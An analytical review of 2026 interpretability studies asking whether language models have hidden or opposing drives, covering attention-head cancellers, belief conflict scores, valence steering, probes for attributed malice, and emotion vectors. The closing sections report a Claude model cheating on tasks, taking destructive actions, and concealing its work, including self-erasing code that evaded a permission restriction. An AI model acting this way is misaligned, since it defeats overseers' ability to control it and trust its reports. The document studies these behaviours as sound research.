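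The cancellers do better here. Wang found that removing the writers, which support the correct answer, lowered accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.6 to 23.4 percentage points. Accuracy with all heads in place was at most 60.8%, so the largest drop must have left it below 38%, worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. We would expect this if the cancellers were now steering the model towards wrong answers, although a bias towards one label could also produce it.

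However, the cancellers' role changes with the task. Some of them support correct answers when the task is to give antonyms, so Wang defines the role only for a particular model, task and readout. The readout compares two labels, so it can't show whether a canceller opposes an outcome or just the token that expresses it. The cancellers respond to the examples in the prompt, but these examples are evidence about which answer is correct, not a reason to want or avoid that answer. Wang's results therefore justify describing the components as opposing, but not as drives.

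A drive may be spread over many attention heads, so examining a single head could miss it. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. When the prompt added that choosing 3 would cause pain, the model almost always avoided it. Bianco and Shiller then took the difference between the model's average internal activity on prompts about pleasure and prompts about pain, and added this vector at various points in the network. At some of the later layers they studied, adding more of the vector shifted the preference between 2 and 3 further. The effects were spread over many heads, with no single head responsible.

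This is some evidence that the model responded to incentives, but not that it weighed points against pain, because it avoided pain almost completely. The model may also have been reacting to the word "pain", since a simple count of the words in the prompts carried much of the same information.

### Two answers in mind

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) developed a score for internal conflict. They gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is New York, then asked "What is the capital of France?" and let it reason in writing before it answered. They call the competing answers "beliefs", meaning internal representations that guide the response, whether or not the model takes them to be true.

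To find out how strongly each answer was present at a given word of the reasoning, they took the model's internal vector from one layer and inserted it in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that layer. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the shares of layers in which the two answers were present. The conflict score at that word is

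c = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|),

and the score for the whole response is the average over its words. Some examples show how it behaves:

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Difference | Calculation | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 × 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 × 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

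The difference between the two answers is zero whether they are equally strong or equally weak, but the conflict score is 81 times higher when they are strong. The score therefore separates two kinds of null behaviour that a net measure would treat as the same. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because two answers at 0.5 produce the same score as one at 1.0 and one at 0.5.

The researchers calculated the score for Llama-3.3-70B on 300 questions, each with two different instructions. When told to treat the user as authoritative, the model adopted the false answer in 39% of cases in the lowest-conflict third and 53% in the highest-conflict third. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% and 7% of cases, respectively. The model followed both instructions more often when the conflict was greater.

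The researchers then increased the conflict by taking cases in which the model had given the true answer, keeping its written reasoning fixed, and adding vectors in which both answers were strongly present. The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the false answer, but in only 1.4% when it favoured the true one.

The conflict score shows that two answers are present, but not that they oppose each other. An answer might be detectable just because the model mentioned it while reasoning. Other experiments in the same paper show that each answer can affect the outcome. Strengthening the answer that Llama hadn't chosen moved the readout towards it in 75.5% of cases when that answer was false and 83.3% when it was true, compared with about half for control vectors. But an answer that affects the readout when strengthened may not affect it at its normal strength. To establish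 cancellation in the high-conflict cases, we would have to remove each answer separately and find that the two removals moved the readout in opposite directions. Even that would only establish cancellation between candidate answers, rather than between drives.

### Acting on a hidden state

Berg and Kaiser (2026) come closer to evidence of a drive in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where valence means how good or bad a state is. They took a model's average activity on short passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted its average activity on passages about states like dread and frustration. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity, which researchers call steering, makes its writing more positive, and subtracting the vector makes it more negative.

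Their main experiment controls for this effect on the writing:

1. Without any steering, the model writes six passages about each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".
2. The researchers run the same text through the model again and steer it only during the passages about one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask in which zone the model would like to continue.

The text is the same whatever the steering, so only the KV cache, the stored results of processing that text, can carry a difference forward. In 160 runs with the model OLMo-2-32B, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily as the steering became more positive. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so the steering wasn't just making one zone's name more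 likely.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering, without explaining what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% at half that strength, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% with random vectors. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences while using the tool to remove the steering. When the model could use a tool to get positive steering, it didn't do so significantly more often than when it had not been steered.

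This is evidence of a tendency that does not appear in any visible text. The tendency also meets the criteria fairly well, because it grows with the strength of the state and affects both the model's choices and which tools it uses. It was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, which had only learnt to predict text, and appeared mainly during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better response in each pair. But the tool experiment involved only one model, and a preference between meaningless zones may not extend to choices that matter.

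The main experiment involves only one influence, so nothing opposes it. A further test adds a second. The researchers had the model write positive passages about a zone, then applied negative steering while it reprocessed them. The steered hidden state opposed the preference expressed in the text, and could reverse the model's preference. At some intermediate steering strength, the two influences should balance, and the model would seem indifferent between the zones although both influences were active. This would be real cancellation, but the experimenters would have created it.

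It is also doubtful that the model was acting on a state of its own. Steering passages about visits by somebody called Maya affected the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. The same steering changed its predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which then applies to anyone choosing between the zones.

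### Missing malice

A tendency that doesn't show in behaviour may be absent. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this for the motives a model attributes to someone else. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments he never gave, and either reports him or stays silent. Compared with people who read the story, language models attribute less malice, and usually more virtue, to Dr Bauer when he reports his colleague. A model might represent the malice but suppress it in its rating, or it might not represent much malice at all.

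Wu and Shi put the story to Gemma 4 12B in the name of 200 simulated respondents for each version. Just before the model gave a rating, they read the motive from its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula trained on other texts. They put this reading and the rating itself on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. When Dr Bauer reported his colleague to the authorities, the results were:

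| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The two malevolent motives had weak internal readings, and the model's ratings of them were not significantly lower. Its ratings of duty and concern for others were much higher than the internal readings. The model therefore seems to overstate duty and concern for others when it answers, without understating the malevolent motives.

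This result would mean little if the probe couldn't detect malice, but the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. The model could also attribute malice in its own words. In a similar story about an insurance company, it named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5–16.3% for people. When the story gave the whistleblower a grudge, the model's rate rose to 55–93%.

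The study shows neither opposing motives nor a hidden malicious one. A little suppression remains possible, because the small gap for intent to harm has the sign that suppression would produce. The probe can also detect only what lies along one direction in the model's activity. Most importantly, these are motives that Gemma attributes to Dr Bauer, so they are not evidence of Gemma's own inclinations. The study is useful here mainly because its method, including the check that the probe could have found a hidden motive, could also be applied to a model's own tendencies.

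### Emotions or situations?

Some evidence about larger tendencies comes from emotion vectors. Anthropic's researchers had a model write stories about 171 human emotions and found a direction in Claude's activity for each. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, asks whether these directions represent states that work like emotions and drive behaviour, or the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left. In the second case, the directions would correlate with emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional terms.

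Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview includes what looks like a pair of opposing drives. Strengthening positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common, while strengthening negative ones made them less common. But strengthening a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, also reduced these actions. Peiris thinks that perfectionism and the negative emotions both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

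The "desperation" vector is also ambiguous. It became more active when Claude was failing at a task and less active when Claude found a way to finish, even by cheating. The drop could be an emotion subsiding, or it could just reflect that Claude was no longer stuck. In earlier experiments on another Claude model, strengthening this vector led to more cheating, but the model's writing showed no sign of desperation.

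Peiris proposes to settle the question by examining episodes in which Claude concealed what it was doing. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. Anthropic's report describes the features active in these episodes, such as one for avoiding suspicion, but doesn't give results for the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors are inactive while the concealment features are strongly active, whatever matters for concealment lies outside the emotion vectors. If they are active in a way that matches the concealment features, that supports the emotional reading. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises, or at the same time. If so, desperation is probably a by-product of the situation, not the cause of the cheating.

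The timing test seems to me more informative than checking whether emotion vectors are active during concealment. People can conceal things calmly, so inactive vectors wouldn't show that desperation plays no part in cheating. Active vectors wouldn't refute the situational reading either, because situations that call for concealment may correlate with fear or excitement in human writing.

The same doubt applies to Berg and Kaiser's valence vector. One of their positive passages describes code that works first time, and a negative one describes a login page that keeps rejecting a password, so the vector may partly represent whether things are going well. That would help explain why it made no difference whether the model or Maya had visited the zone. But a drive need not be an emotion. If a model reliably steers towards situations where things go well, and changes its methods when circumstances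 change, it meets the criteria for a drive under either interpretation of the vector.
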